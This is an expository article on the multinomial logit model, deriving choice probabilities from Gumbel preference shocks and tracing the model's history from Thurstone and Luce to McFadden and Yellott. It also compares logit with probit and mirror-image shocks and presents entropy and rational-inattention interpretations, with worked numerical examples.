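# Extreme value preference shocks and the multinomial logit model of best responses

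## What the model assumes about a person choosing among options

The multinomial logit model gives the probability that a person picks each option from a finite list, such as ways to commute, occupations or moves in a game. It assumes that the person assigns each option a number, called its utility, and picks the option with the highest utility. Each utility has a fixed part, which the modeler specifies, and a random part, which economists call a preference shock or taste shock. If the shocks are independent draws from the same type 1 extreme value (Gumbel) distribution, the choice probabilities take the logit form. Train (2003), in *Logit*, describes it as the easiest and most widely used model of choice among discrete options, and attributes its popularity to its closed formula, which is easy to interpret.

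Economists needed such a model because the usual theory of demand explains how much of a good people buy. A household can buy somewhat fewer potatoes when their price rises, but a commuter facing a higher bus fare either takes the bus that morning or does not. *Quantal Choice Analysis* (McFadden, 1976) lists occupation, family size, workplace location and the brand of a durable good among such decisions. The share of a population that picks each option can still vary smoothly. In a recollection for Access Magazine, McFadden described how the costs and other attributes of the options fix a tipping point in the distribution of tastes. People on one side take the bus and people on the other drive, so a higher fare moves the point and changes the shares.

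### The agent and the observer

Number the options from 1 to J. The utility of option i is

U_i = v_i + σε_i

Here v_i is the systematic utility, the part the model specifies before adding any shock. The preference shock is ε_i, and the scale σ is a positive number that multiplies all the shocks. A random utility model is any model in which the agent maximizes a sum of this form, whatever distribution the shocks have.

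The agent sees the utility U_i of every option and chooses the option with the largest. Ties have probability zero when the shocks are continuous, so one option is best and the agent picks it without any randomness. In game theory, a best response is an action that gives a player the highest payoff given what the other players do. The agent's choice is a best response in this sense when the utilities are payoffs.

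An observer is worse placed. The observer might be an econometrician with a travel survey, or an opponent in a game, and knows the v_i and the distribution of the shocks but not the shocks themselves. The most such an observer can work out is a probability for each option:

P_i = Pr(v_i + σε_i ≥ v_j + σε_j for every other option j)

Suppose an agent faces three options with systematic utilities v = (1, 0.5, 0) and σ = 1. If the shocks are 0.2, 1.1 and −0.3, the utilities are 1.2, 1.6 and −0.3, so the agent chooses option 2. An observer who knew only the systematic utilities would reasonably have predicted option 1 and been wrong, even though the agent made no error in reasoning.

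In *The Scientific Contributions of James Heckman and Daniel McFadden* (2000), written for the economics prize the two men shared that year, the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences divides utility into two parts, both deterministic for any given person. The first reflects tastes common to everyone with the same observed attributes, such as age and income, and the second reflects the person's own departures from those tastes. The departures become random variables only because the analyst draws the person at random from a population. Psychologists had more often treated choice itself as probabilistic, but the formulas are the same under either interpretation.

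### The Gumbel distribution

A standard Gumbel shock falls below x with probability

F(x) = exp(−exp(−x))

The corresponding density, exp(−x − exp(−x)), has a single mode at 0. The mean is about 0.577 (Euler's constant), and the variance is π²/6, or about 1.64, for a standard deviation of about 1.28. The upper tail is much longer than the lower one. A shock above 2 occurs in about one draw in eight, while a shock below −2 occurs in about one in 1,600. In this model, an option therefore sometimes gets a large unexplained boost but almost never an equally large penalty.

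Multiplying a standard Gumbel draw by σ leaves the mode at 0, moves the mean to 0.577σ and makes the variance σ²π²/6. The nonzero mean does not change the ranking of the options, because it adds the same 0.577σ to the expected utility of each. To simulate the model, one can draw u uniformly between 0 and 1 and compute −ln(−ln u), which is a standard Gumbel draw.

The name "extreme value" comes from the study of maxima. Yellott (1977) recounts in *The Relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment* that the largest of many independent draws, suitably shifted and rescaled, can approach only three kinds of limiting distribution as the number of draws grows. The Gumbel is one of them. The choice model does not require a person's taste for an option, such as the bus, to be the maximum of anything.

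Names and symbols for the distribution vary, especially in the older literature. Yellott calls it "double exponential", which other writers use for the Laplace distribution, and McFadden in 1976 called it "Weibull", which now usually means a different distribution. The scale is more confusing because sources define it differently. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences also writes σ, but its σ multiplies the systematic utilities, so it is the inverse of the σ used here (and its formula for the distribution of a single shock lacks a minus sign). Lecture notes from EPFL, the technical university in Lausanne, use μ for that inverse and give the variance as π²/(6μ²).

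### What "independent and identically distributed" rules out

The shocks must meet two strong conditions. They must be independent, meaning that one draw carries no information about another, and identically distributed, meaning that all come from the same distribution with the same scale. Bierlaire specifies in *Logit with multiple alternatives* that both conditions apply across people as well as across options.

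Independence rules out any influence on the shocks that some options share and others do not. McFadden gives the example of a choice between a pony and two bicycles that differ only in color and trim. Some people prefer machines to animals. If the model has no variable for that taste, it ends up in the shocks, and a person with a high shock for one bicycle will tend to have a high shock for the other, which independent draws cannot reproduce. Where the data allow it, a researcher can measure the taste and include it in the systematic utility v_i. Whether independence is a reasonable assumption therefore depends on how well the systematic utilities capture the tastes that link some options.

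Correlated errors are not a problem for the model when they come from a cause that affects all the options equally. The psychologist Louis Thurstone, whose work the model descends from, worried about judges in a generous mood, who see more merit than usual in every handwriting specimen, so that their errors rise and fall together. But if the mood adds the same amount to each option, it cancels out of every comparison, and Yellott points out that the distribution of such a common term has no effect on choice probabilities.

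The assumption that shocks are independent across people and occasions matters when a dataset includes the same person more than once. A commuter who detests buses for reasons the survey missed will detest them on all five mornings in the sample, but a model that draws new shocks each morning treats those unrecorded reasons as unrelated from one morning to the next.

The model assumes that the shocks are identically distributed, so they have the same spread for every option. This holds even though an observer may know quite well how much people like a restaurant they have visited for years and have little idea how much they will like one that opened last week. The model also gives careful and careless survey respondents the same σ, unless the modeler lets σ differ between them.

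### The formula and a worked example

Under these assumptions the choice probabilities are

P_i = exp(v_i/σ) / Σ_j exp(v_j/σ)

where the sum runs over all the available options, i included. This is the multinomial logit rule. To use it, divide each systematic utility by σ, exponentiate, and take each option's share of the total. The proof takes a short integral. For the three options with v = (1, 0.5, 0) the arithmetic runs as follows.

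| Option | v_i | exp(v_i/σ), σ = 1 | P_i, σ = 1 | exp(v_i/σ), σ = 0.5 | P_i, σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.51 | 7.39 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1.65 | 0.31 | 2.72 | 0.24 |
| 3 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.19 | 1.00 | 0.09 |
| Total | | 5.37 | 1 | 11.11 | 1 |

(The rounded probabilities for σ = 1 add to 1.01.)

With σ = 1, the person chooses option 1, which has the highest systematic utility, only about half the time, and still chooses option 3, which has the lowest, nearly a fifth of the time. Halving σ raises option 1's probability to two thirds because the shocks have less effect. With the shocks from the morning described earlier (0.2, 1.1 and −0.3), σ = 0.5 gives utilities of 1.1, 1.05 and −0.15, so option 1 now narrowly beats option 2. As σ shrinks toward zero, the shocks stop mattering and the person always chooses option 1, as in textbook utility maximization with nothing hidden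 from the observer. As σ grows without limit, each option's probability approaches one third.

Every option has a positive probability, however bad it is. If an option is impossible for a person, such as driving for someone without a car, the modeler has to remove it from the list, because a low v_i makes its probability small but not zero.

### From Thurstone to McFadden

The idea of a noisy utility is older than its use in economics. In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), Thurstone noted that people who repeatedly compare the same two weights or handwriting samples do not always give the same answer. He supposed that each object sets off a process in the observer that fluctuates around a typical value, and that the observer reports whichever object has the higher value at that moment. His general law assumed normally distributed fluctuations, which could be correlated and have a different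 spread for each object. He then simplified it in steps, ending with Case V, which has equal spreads and no correlation and which he thought fit for "rather coarse scaling". The logit model makes the same simplification but with an extreme value distribution, so by his standards it is also coarse.

Normal shocks are easy to handle when there are two options. With more than two, they give no convenient formula for the choice probabilities, and computing these numerically was a serious obstacle for decades. McFadden reported in 1976 that the computation was elementary for three options, demanding for four or five, and impractical beyond that. Simulation methods later made it easier.

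In 1959 R. Duncan Luce, another psychologist, started from a condition on the choice probabilities and assumed nothing about what goes on inside the chooser. Under his choice axiom, the odds between two options stay the same when other options are added, a property now known as independence of irrelevant alternatives. It follows that each option has a positive number w_i and that its probability is w_i divided by the sum of all the w_j. Writing w_i as exp(v_i/σ) gives the logit rule without using shocks or maximization.

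Luce noticed that his axiom was close to Thurstone's theory, though the two look unrelated. According to Yellott, Luce's 1959 book has a table showing that the axiom and Case V make almost the same predictions for choices between two options. Ernest Adams and Samuel Messick had already found in 1957 that for the predictions on pairs to match exactly, the difference between two shocks must follow a logistic distribution, whose curve is hard to tell from the normal by eye. That left open what distribution the shocks themselves should have, and whether the match could extend to choices among more than two options.

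The economist Jacob Marschak brought both lines of work into economics in 1960. He proved, partly in joint work with H. D. Block, that every model of Luce's type agrees with some random utility model, but the proof did not identify the distribution of the shocks. Eric Holman and A. A. J. Marley found that the Gumbel distribution works for any number of options. Most readers learned of their result from a 1965 survey by Luce and Patrick Suppes. Yellott credits both men, while McFadden and Train mention only Marley.

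McFadden came to the subject in 1965, when he wrote a computer program to estimate a multinomial logit model for Phoebe Cottingham's study of how highway routes are selected. He later acknowledged that biostatisticians had reached the same formula through work on bioassay, and Henri Theil and John Cragg through an earlier study of travel decisions. McFadden added an economic model in which each person in a population maximizes utility and the analyst has incomplete data about them. He set this out in *Conditional Logit Analysis of Qualitative Choice Behavior*, a 1972 working paper published in 1974. He also proved a converse to the Holman and Marley result. If the shocks are independent and identically distributed and the probabilities follow the logit rule, then the shocks must be Gumbel, given a technical condition on their distribution.

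Yellott removed the technical condition and found how much data the converse needs. Choices between pairs are not enough, since other (rather strange) distributions produce the same pair probabilities. Once the data include choices among three options as well, only the Gumbel distribution fits. He also gave a reason to use the Gumbel that does not start from the logit formula. A person choosing one drink from a cup of coffee, a cup of tea and a glass of milk has some chance of taking coffee. It seems reasonable that this chance should not change if the person is instead offered ten identical servings of each drink and can still take only one. Among models with independent and identically distributed shocks, only the Gumbel guarantees this for every number of copies. This condition is much weaker than Luce's axiom, since it applies only when all three drinks are multiplied by the same number.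 It does not determine what should happen when only the coffee comes in ten cups.

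## Deriving the choice probabilities from the shocks

### Integrating over the shock of the chosen option

The logit formula follows from the Gumbel assumption by evaluating one integral. Mukoyama (2019) evaluates it for a general σ in *Discrete Choice with Random Utility*, and the steps here are the same except for a shorter final substitution.

Take option i and suppose for the moment that its shock equals x. Option i beats option j if v_i + σx ≥ v_j + σε_j, which rearranges to

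ε_j ≤ x + (v_i − v_j)/σ

Putting the right-hand side into the Gumbel distribution function gives the probability of this event:

exp(−exp(−x) · exp((v_j − v_i)/σ))

Because the shocks are independent, the probability that option i beats every rival is the product of J − 1 such terms. Multiplying exponentials adds their exponents, so the product equals

exp(−exp(−x) · Σ_{j≠i} exp((v_j − v_i)/σ))

The observer does not know x. To average over it, multiply by the density of the shock, exp(−x) · exp(−exp(−x)), and integrate over all x. The second factor of the density is the term that the sum lacks, the one for j = i, since exp((v_i − v_i)/σ) = 1. Write A_i for the full sum Σ_j exp((v_j − v_i)/σ), with i now included. Then

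P_i = ∫ exp(−x) · exp(−A_i exp(−x)) dx

Now substitute t = exp(−x), so that dt = −exp(−x) dx. As x runs from −∞ to ∞, t runs from ∞ down to 0, and the minus sign reverses the limits:

P_i = ∫₀^∞ exp(−A_i t) dt = 1/A_i

Multiplying the top and bottom of 1/A_i by exp(v_i/σ) gives exp(v_i/σ) / Σ_j exp(v_j/σ), the logit formula.

### Merging the rivals into one

A second proof takes a little longer but explains more. Let w_j = exp(v_j/σ). The utility of option j falls below u with probability

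Pr(U_j ≤ u) = exp(−w_j exp(−u/σ))

The best of several options has utility below u only if all of them do. Multiplying the probabilities adds the w's, so

Pr(max_j U_j ≤ u) = exp(−(Σ_j w_j) exp(−u/σ))

This is the distribution of the utility of a single option whose systematic utility is σ log Σ_j w_j and whose shock is Gumbel with the same σ. The largest of several independent Gumbel variables with a common scale is also Gumbel with that scale, a property called max-stability. We can therefore replace any group of options with one composite option when computing probabilities.

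The other ingredient is the difference between two independent standard Gumbel shocks. Given that ε_1 = x, the chance that ε_2 − ε_1 ≤ d is exp(−exp(−d) exp(−x)). Averaging over x with the substitution used before gives

Pr(ε_2 − ε_1 ≤ d) = ∫₀^∞ exp(−t(1 + exp(−d))) dt = 1/(1 + exp(−d))

which is the logistic distribution function.

Now merge all the rivals of option i into one composite option with systematic utility R_i = σ log Σ_{j≠i} w_j. The person faces a choice between two options and takes i with probability

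P_i = 1/(1 + exp(−(v_i − R_i)/σ)) = w_i / (w_i + Σ_{j≠i} w_j)

In the earlier example with v = (1, 0.5, 0) and σ = 1, options 2 and 3 together are equivalent to a single option with systematic utility log(1.65 + 1) = 0.97. Option 1 has a systematic utility of 1, which is slightly higher, so the person picks it only about half the time.

Yellott derives the formula by turning the maximum into a minimum. The quantity exp(−U_j/σ) follows an exponential distribution with rate w_j, and it is smallest for the option with the highest utility. For independent exponential variables, the probability that variable i is the smallest is w_i divided by the sum of the rates.

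### The expected utility of the best option

Max-stability also gives the distribution of the utility that the person ends up with. It is Gumbel with scale σ, and its mode is the log-sum, σ log Σ_j exp(v_j/σ). Since the mean of a Gumbel variable lies 0.577σ above its mode,

E[max_j U_j] = σ log Σ_j exp(v_j/σ) + 0.577σ

Mukoyama centers the shocks on zero, so the last term is absent from that version.

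In the three-option example, the log-sum is 1.68 and the expected utility is 2.26. A person who had to commit to option 1 before seeing the shocks would expect only 1.58, so being able to choose after seeing them is worth 0.68. This gain is at most σ log J, which it reaches when all J options have the same systematic utility, and it vanishes as σ goes to zero. For small σ, the log-sum is therefore a smooth approximation to the highest v_j, which has a kink where one option overtakes another.

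Differentiating the log-sum gives back the choice probabilities:

∂/∂v_i [σ log Σ_j exp(v_j/σ)] = σ · (1/σ) exp(v_i/σ) / Σ_j exp(v_j/σ) = P_i

A small improvement in option i raises the log-sum by about P_i times the improvement, because nearly all the benefit goes to the share P_i of people who already choose it. Some others switch to it, but they were close to indifferent and gain almost nothing. In the example, raising v_1 from 1 to 1.1 raises the log-sum by 0.052, close to P_1 times 0.1, which is 0.051.

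Nothing in that reasoning depends on the Gumbel distribution. Leonardi (1982), in *The Structures of Random Utility Models*, proves that the derivative of the expected maximum equals the choice probability for any smooth joint distribution of the shocks with finite means, including correlated ones. What the Gumbel adds is a formula for the expected maximum that one can write down. (Economists also use the log-sum to measure welfare.)

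### The same utility whichever option wins

One might expect a person who ends up with a poor option to be worse off on average than a person who ends up with a good one. In this model that is false. Let W = Σ_j w_j. The probability that the person chooses i and obtains a utility of at most u is the integral, up to u, of the density of U_i times the probability that all the rivals are lower:

∫_{−∞}^u (w_i/σ) exp(−s/σ) exp(−W exp(−s/σ)) ds = (w_i/W) · exp(−W exp(−u/σ))

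The first factor on the right is P_i and the second is the distribution function of the maximum. Because the joint probability is the product of the two, knowing which option the person chose gives no information about the utility they obtained.

In the example, people who choose option 1 and people who choose option 3 both have an average utility of 2.26. Option 3 has a systematic utility of 0, so the average shock among those who choose it is 2.26, compared with 1.26 among those who choose option 1. In general, the average shock of option i among those who choose it is 0.577 − log P_i, which is larger for less popular options.

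De Palma and Kilani (2007), in *Invariance of conditional maximum utility*, study this distribution because analysts often use the maximum utility to measure what consumers gain from a choice. Fosgerau, Lindberg and colleagues (2015), in *Invariance of the Distribution of the Maximum*, note that analysis is much easier when the maximum is independent of the option that attains it. Some non-Gumbel utilities also have this property. Mattsson, Weibull and Lindberg (2014), in *Extreme values, invariance and choice probabilities*, show that independent utilities have it exactly when their distribution functions are powers of one another.

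Suppose that U_j has distribution function G(u)^{w_j} for some continuous G. If the w's are whole numbers, U_j is distributed as the largest of w_j independent draws from G. By symmetry, each of the W = Σ_j w_j draws is equally likely to be the largest overall, so option i is best with probability w_i/W, whatever G is. This formula has the same form as the logit, but its derivation does not assume a Gumbel distribution.

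### What it takes to force the Gumbel distribution

That example shows that the logit formula alone does not imply Gumbel shocks. Yellott's converse also assumes that each utility is a constant plus a shock, and that the shocks are independent draws from one distribution. The difference between two shocks must have a distribution function that is continuous and strictly increasing over the whole real line. As the constants vary, the model must produce exactly the sets of choice probabilities that satisfy Luce's axiom, for every subset of three or more options. Under these conditions, and only under them, the shocks have distribution function exp(−exp(−(ax + b))) with a > 0, which is a Gumbel up to shift and scale.

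The last condition applies to all the choice probabilities the model could produce. An analyst cannot infer the shape of the shock distribution from a single table of market shares, because if each option's v_i can be chosen freely, any of the distributions that Yellott allows can match the table.

The proof starts from the fact that choices among three options reveal the joint distribution of two differences. With σ = 1, P_1 is the probability that ε_2 − ε_1 ≤ v_1 − v_2 and ε_3 − ε_1 ≤ v_1 − v_3, so varying the v's traces out the joint distribution completely. Yellott then uses characteristic functions. The characteristic function of a random variable X is the mean of exp(itX) as a function of t, and it determines the distribution of X. If shocks with characteristic functions f and g produce the same differences, then

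g(s) g(t) g(−s − t) = f(s) f(t) f(−s − t)

for all s and t. When f belongs to the Gumbel distribution it is never zero, so one can divide by it. The ratio h = g/f then satisfies h(s)h(t) = h(s + t), whose only admissible solutions are exp(ibt). Multiplying by exp(ibt) merely shifts the distribution by b, so g belongs to a shifted Gumbel. McFadden's earlier proof assumed what the University of Chicago's *Conditional Logit Models* (2023) calls "translation completeness", a condition that a distribution meets if, for example, its characteristic function is never zero. Yellott does not have to assume this of the unknown distribution, since the known one, the Gumbel, already has the property.

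Dropping any of the conditions lets other distributions in:

- **Only pairs of options.** The mirror image of the Gumbel gives the same pair probabilities, since reversing the sign of both shocks leaves the distribution of their difference unchanged. R. G. Laha constructed a stranger example in 1964, related to neither the Gumbel nor its mirror image, whose characteristic function takes up at least a page. Normal shocks are an exception here, because their pair probabilities do identify them.
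- **Shocks that are not independent.** A term common to all the options cancels, as with Thurstone's generous judges, so adding one to Gumbel shocks changes their distribution but not the logit probabilities. Yellott concludes that without independence there is no hope of recovering the distribution from choices.
- **Utilities that are not sums.** Any increasing transformation of the utilities preserves their order. Exponentiating U_i/σ gives w_i multiplied by a positive shock with distribution function exp(−1/y), and the choices are the same as before.

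Shocks confined to a finite interval cannot produce the logit. As the number of servings of each drink in Yellott's example grows, the largest shock among each drink's servings approaches the upper limit of the interval, so the probability of choosing the drink with the highest systematic utility approaches one. Under the logit, that drink's share would stay the same.

Three options are not enough to identify every shock distribution, though Yellott at first suspected they were. *On a functional equation related to Thurstone models* (Yellott, 1978) gives infinitely many pairs of different distributions that no experiment with three options can tell apart. Their characteristic functions are zero over whole intervals, so the division step fails, but the result for the Gumbel still holds.

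### Many unseen sub-options

The converse shows what an exact logit implies about the shocks, but not why we should expect them to be Gumbel. Extreme value theory provides a reason. A shopper who chooses among districts of a city is choosing among hundreds of shops, but the data include only the district. If the shopper goes to the best shop, the utility of a district is the highest utility among its shops.

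Suppose that district i has n shops, all with systematic utility v_i, and that each shop has its own independent shock from an exponential distribution with mean σ. All n shocks fall below σ(log n + y) with probability

(1 − exp(−y)/n)^n → exp(−exp(−y)) as n grows

The best shop in the district therefore has utility v_i + σ log n plus σ times a shock that is approximately standard Gumbel. The approximation is good quite early: at y = 0 the exact probability with ten shops is 0.349, against a limit of 0.368. If every district has n shops, σ log n cancels from the comparison and the logit formula follows. If district i has n_i shops, its probability approaches

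P_i = n_i exp(v_i/σ) / Σ_j n_j exp(v_j/σ)

so a modeler who leaves out the number of shops will mistake size for attractiveness.

Leonardi proves a more general version in which a person samples alternatives at random, with a fixed probability of drawing from each group, and keeps the best one found so far. Whether a logit with a stable σ emerges depends on the upper tail of the individual shocks, in particular on their hazard rate, which at x is the density at x divided by the probability of exceeding x. If the hazard rate approaches a positive, finite limit as x grows, the choice probabilities converge to a logit and σ is the reciprocal of that limit. The table groups some common distributions by how their maxima behave.

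| Distribution of each sub-option's shock | Limit of the rescaled maximum | Spread of the maximum as n grows |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential, gamma, logistic | Gumbel | Settles at a constant |
| Normal | Gumbel | Shrinks slowly toward zero |
| Lognormal | Gumbel | Grows without limit |
| Pareto, Cauchy | Another extreme value type | Grows without limit |
| Uniform, beta | Another extreme value type | Shrinks toward zero |

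Most people would assume normal shocks, but with these the scale of the maximum shrinks as the number of sub-options n grows. For standard normal shocks it is about 1/√(2 log n), which is 0.33 for 100 sub-options and 0.23 for 10,000. In the limit, the option with the highest systematic utility is always chosen, but this has little practical relevance, since Leonardi calculates that it would take about 5 × 10²¹ alternatives to bring the scale down to 0.1. For any realistic number the logit is still a good approximation, but an estimate of σ made with one number of sub-options is wrong for another. Leonardi adds that in data on urban trips and similar choices, dispersion seems to rise with the number of alternatives, the opposite of what normal shocks imply. By contrast, the maxima of lognormal shocks spread out so much that differences in v_i stop mattering, and only the numbers of sub-options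 affect the choice.

The argument does not apply to a commuter choosing between one bus and one car, because neither has hidden sub-options to take a maximum over. It also assumes that the shocks of the sub-options are independent. If all the shops in a district share an unrecorded advantage, such as easy parking, that advantage shifts the district's maximum by the same amount however many shops there are, and no theorem implies that the advantage has a Gumbel distribution. Even if a logit fits well, one cannot infer the distribution of individual shops' shocks from it, because many distributions lead to the same limit.

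### Normal and mirror-image shocks

The usual alternative to extreme value shocks is the independent probit, which has the normal shocks of Thurstone's Case V. Only half of the second proof works for it. The difference between two normal variables is normal, but the largest of several is not, so the competing actions cannot be treated as a single action with a normal shock.

Carson, Sun and Sun (2024), in *Random Utility Models with Skewed Random Components*, consider a less familiar alternative, the smallest extreme value distribution. It is the mirror image of the Gumbel, with distribution function 1 − exp(−exp(x)) and a long lower tail. They came across it when they accidentally flipped a sign while simulating Gumbel draws and found that their estimates drifted as they added options. The mistake is to code ln(−ln u) instead of −ln(−ln u), and a test with two options will not reveal it.

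With three options the probabilities differ. Let a_i = exp(−v_i/σ). Option 1 loses if option 2 beats it or option 3 beats it. Adding the two probabilities counts the cases where both beat it twice, so one has to subtract those cases once. Reversing all the signs turns each piece into a Gumbel calculation, and the result is

P_1 = 1 − a_1/(a_1 + a_2) − a_1/(a_1 + a_3) + a_1/(a_1 + a_2 + a_3)

For J options, the formula has 2^(J−1) terms, one for each set of rivals, including the empty set. The next table shows the running example under all three distributions, with each shock's variance set to π²/6.

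| Option | v_i | Gumbel (logit) | Normal (probit) | Mirror image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.506 | 0.502 | 0.540 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.307 | 0.313 | 0.307 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.186 | 0.184 | 0.153 |

The logit and probit probabilities differ by less than one percentage point, which fits the old view among econometricians that the two models are practically interchangeable. The mirror image of the extreme value distribution gives the best option a higher probability and the worst option a lower one, because it lacks the long upper tail that occasionally produces a shock large enough for a poor option to be chosen.

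Choice probabilities differ more between shock distributions when there are more options. Carson and colleagues imagine customers who choose among five pairs of running shoes with systematic utilities of 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 1.5 and 2. With Gumbel shocks, the worst pair gets 7.6% of sales and the best gets 43.7%. These shares are 3.2% and 52.7% with mirror-image shocks, and about 6% and 45% with normal shocks. The model with mirror-image shocks violates independence of irrelevant alternatives even though its shocks are independent and identically distributed, so that property depends on the Gumbel shape as well as on independent shocks.

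Carson and colleagues say the choice between the two distributions depends on whether private information is more likely to raise or lower an option's utility. This wording is a little misleading, because the difference that matters is which tail is long. A standard Gumbel shock is positive 63% of the time but below its mean 57% of the time, and the location of the zero has no effect on choices.

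These comparisons hold the systematic utilities fixed. In practice, an analyst estimates them, and the estimates absorb part of the error. Carson and colleagues simulated 10,000 choices among eight options using mirror-image shocks and true coefficients of 1, 2 and 1. The ordinary logit estimates were 1.48, 2.99 and 1.49, which are about 50% too large but have nearly the right ratios.

They also fitted the three models to standard data sets on choices of where to fish, hypothetical vehicles, brands of saltine cracker, and ways for coal-fired power plants to cut nitrogen oxide emissions. They report that smallest extreme value shocks fit better than Gumbel shocks on every data set. In the power plant data, however, the shock is added to a cost that the manager minimizes. Minimizing a cost is the same as maximizing its negative, and the negative of a smallest extreme value shock is a Gumbel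 shock, so the better-fitting formula there is the ordinary logit. The table below sorts the log-likelihoods by formula; values closer to zero indicate a better fit.

| Data | Choices | Options | Logit formula | Mirror-image formula | Independent normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fishing | 1,182 | 4 | −1215.14 | −1213.21 | −1218.93 |
| Vehicles | 4,654 | 6 | −7394.62 | −7388.75 | −7389.50 |
| Crackers | 3,289 | 4 | −3347.61 | −3347.13 | −3344.51 |
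| Power plants, deregulated | 227 | 15 | −339.07 | −345.35 | −343.21 |
| Power plants, public | 113 | 15 | −78.46 | −86.30 | −82.38 |
| Power plants, regulated | 292 | 15 | −359.74 | −364.99 | −365.96 |

With this sorting, the logit formula fits best in three rows, the mirror image in two and the normal in one. The logit leads the mirror image by 5 to 8 points for the power plants, on a few hundred choices at most. The mirror image leads by 6 points for vehicles, but on 4,654 choices, and by a negligible half point for crackers. For fishing, the two models' predicted probabilities have a correlation of 0.998.

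## Deciding what the shocks stand for

So far the shocks have stood for tastes that the person knows and the observer does not, but the logit formula doesn't require this. In the running example with σ = 1, the formula gives option 3 a 19% share. The people who choose it may have good reasons for liking it that the model leaves out. They may have misjudged the options and would have been happier with option 1. They may have suspected that something better was on the list but decided that finding it was not worth the trouble. Or there may be no such people, because a programmer replaced a maximum with the logit formula to get a smooth function that is easier to compute with.

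A modeler has to pick one of these readings because they have different implications for welfare and for what could change σ. If the shocks are tastes that people know they have, σ measures the spread of their unrecorded reasons, and a clearer brochure would not change it. If the shocks are mistakes, σ measures how badly people judge, and a clearer brochure or some practice should reduce it. Manski and Sheshinski (2023), in *The Subtlety of Optimal Paternalism in a Population with Bounded Rationality*, think it plausible that people judge less accurately when they face more options, in which case σ rises as the list grows. If paying attention takes effort, σ measures how much effort information takes. If the shocks are only a smoothing device, σ is a setting that the programmer picks rather than estimates from data, and it only has to be small enough that halving it barely changes the results.

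### Logit without any shocks

Suppose a person picks the probabilities P_i directly, so as to maximize

Σ_i P_i v_i + σH(P), where H(P) = −Σ_i P_i log P_i

H is the entropy of the choice, a measure of how unpredictable it is. It is zero when one option is certain and reaches log J when all J options are equally likely. The probabilities must add to one, so the Lagrangian, with multiplier κ, is

L = Σ_i P_i v_i − σ Σ_i P_i log P_i + κ(1 − Σ_i P_i)

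Setting its derivative with respect to P_i to zero gives

v_i − σ log P_i − σ − κ = 0

and therefore P_i = exp(v_i/σ) · exp(−1 − κ/σ). The last factor is the same for every option. Since the probabilities add to one, it must equal 1/Σ_j exp(v_j/σ), and the result is the logit formula. The objective is strictly concave, so there is no other maximum. No option gets probability zero, because the entropy rises infinitely steeply as a probability leaves zero.

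To find the value of the maximum, take the logarithm of the logit formula, multiply by σP_i and add up over the options. This gives

σ log Σ_j exp(v_j/σ) = Σ_i P_i v_i + σH(P)

The left side is the log-sum, derived in the previous section as the expected utility of the best option (up to a constant). In the running example with σ = 1, the average systematic utility is 0.66 and the entropy is 1.02, which add to the log-sum of 1.68. Always choosing option 1 would give only 1 + 0 = 1, and choosing each option with equal probability would give 0.5 + 1.10 = 1.60.

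The meaning of σH depends on what the shocks stand for. If they are tastes that people know they have, σH is the benefit people get from choosing options they happen to like. The previous section's formula for the shock of the chosen option is 0.577 − log P_i, and its average over everyone is 0.577 + H. Fosgerau, Melo and colleagues (2017) show in *Discrete Choice and Rational Inattention* that other continuous shock distributions, including correlated ones, have a "generalized entropy" that takes the place of H. Probit probabilities, for example, maximize average utility plus such a term.

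One can instead treat the entropy term as a saving of effort. Mattsson and Weibull (2000), in *Probabilistic Choice as a Result of Mistakes*, describe a person who must make an effort to avoid mistakes in carrying out a choice. The logit follows if choosing uniformly at random takes no effort and choosing with any other probabilities P takes effort σ(log J − H(P)). This differs from −σH(P) only by a constant, so the person picks the same probabilities as before. In the example, the effort is 0.08, which leaves 0.58 of the 0.66. Steverson, Brandenburger and Glimcher (2016), in *Rational Imprecision*, also use the reduction in entropy to measure the effort of reducing mistakes.

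### When the person has to find out the payoffs

A person with control costs knows every v_i and only has trouble acting on that knowledge. In Christopher Sims's theory of rational inattention, the person does not know the payoffs, and learning about them is costly. *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices* (Matějka and McKay, 2015) applies the theory to choice from a finite list. The person starts with a prior belief about the payoffs v = (v_1, …, v_J), may ask any questions about them, and then takes the option that looks best. The questions cost σ times the expected fall in the entropy of the person's beliefs. That fall is proportional to the expected number of yes-or-no questions the person needs.

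It would be wasteful to pay for two different answers that lead to the same choice. One can therefore describe the whole plan by the probabilities P_i(v) of choosing option i when the true payoffs are v. Let q_i be the average of P_i(v) over the prior, which is the chance of ending up with option i before any learning. The cost is then

σ[−Σ_i q_i log q_i + E Σ_i P_i(v) log P_i(v)]

where E averages over the prior. The condition for a maximum has one more term than before, σ log q_i:

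v_i − σ log P_i(v) + σ log q_i − κ(v) = 0

Solving it gives Matějka and McKay's formula:

P_i(v) = q_i exp(v_i/σ) / Σ_j q_j exp(v_j/σ)

This is a logit in which σ log q_i is added to the payoff of option i. The person chooses the weights q_i as part of their plan, to maximize the prior average of σ log Σ_j q_j exp(v_j/σ). The weights are all equal, and the formula reduces to the plain logit, if the options are exchangeable in the prior, meaning that swapping their labels would not change the person's beliefs. The options' payoffs must also differ some of the time, or the person would have nothing to learn. Under these two conditions, the choice probabilities do not depend on any other feature of the prior.

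A commuter with σ = 0.5 can take a train with a payoff of 0.5, or a bus with a payoff of 1 on fast mornings and 0 on slow ones. The commuter knows how often the bus is fast and can give up some payoff to learn about today's bus. With two options, the weights have an exact solution, which gives the following shares.

| Mornings when the bus is fast | Weight on the bus | Takes the bus, fast morning | Takes the bus, slow morning |
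|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 73% | 27% |
| 40% | 0.28 | 52% | 13% |
| 30% | 0.07 | 16% | 3% |
| 25% | 0 | 0% | 0% |

The payoffs on a fast morning are the same in every row, but the commuter's behavior changes. The plain logit holds only in the top row. When the bus is fast on fewer than 27% of mornings, the commuter stops checking and always takes the train, which a plain logit cannot reproduce.

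An analyst with data from the 40% row could fit a logit perfectly by giving the bus a constant of −0.46, and might conclude that the commuter dislikes buses. Suppose the company then makes the bus fast on half of all mornings. If the analyst treats the constant as a fixed taste, they would still predict a 52% share on fast mornings, but the true share would be 73%.

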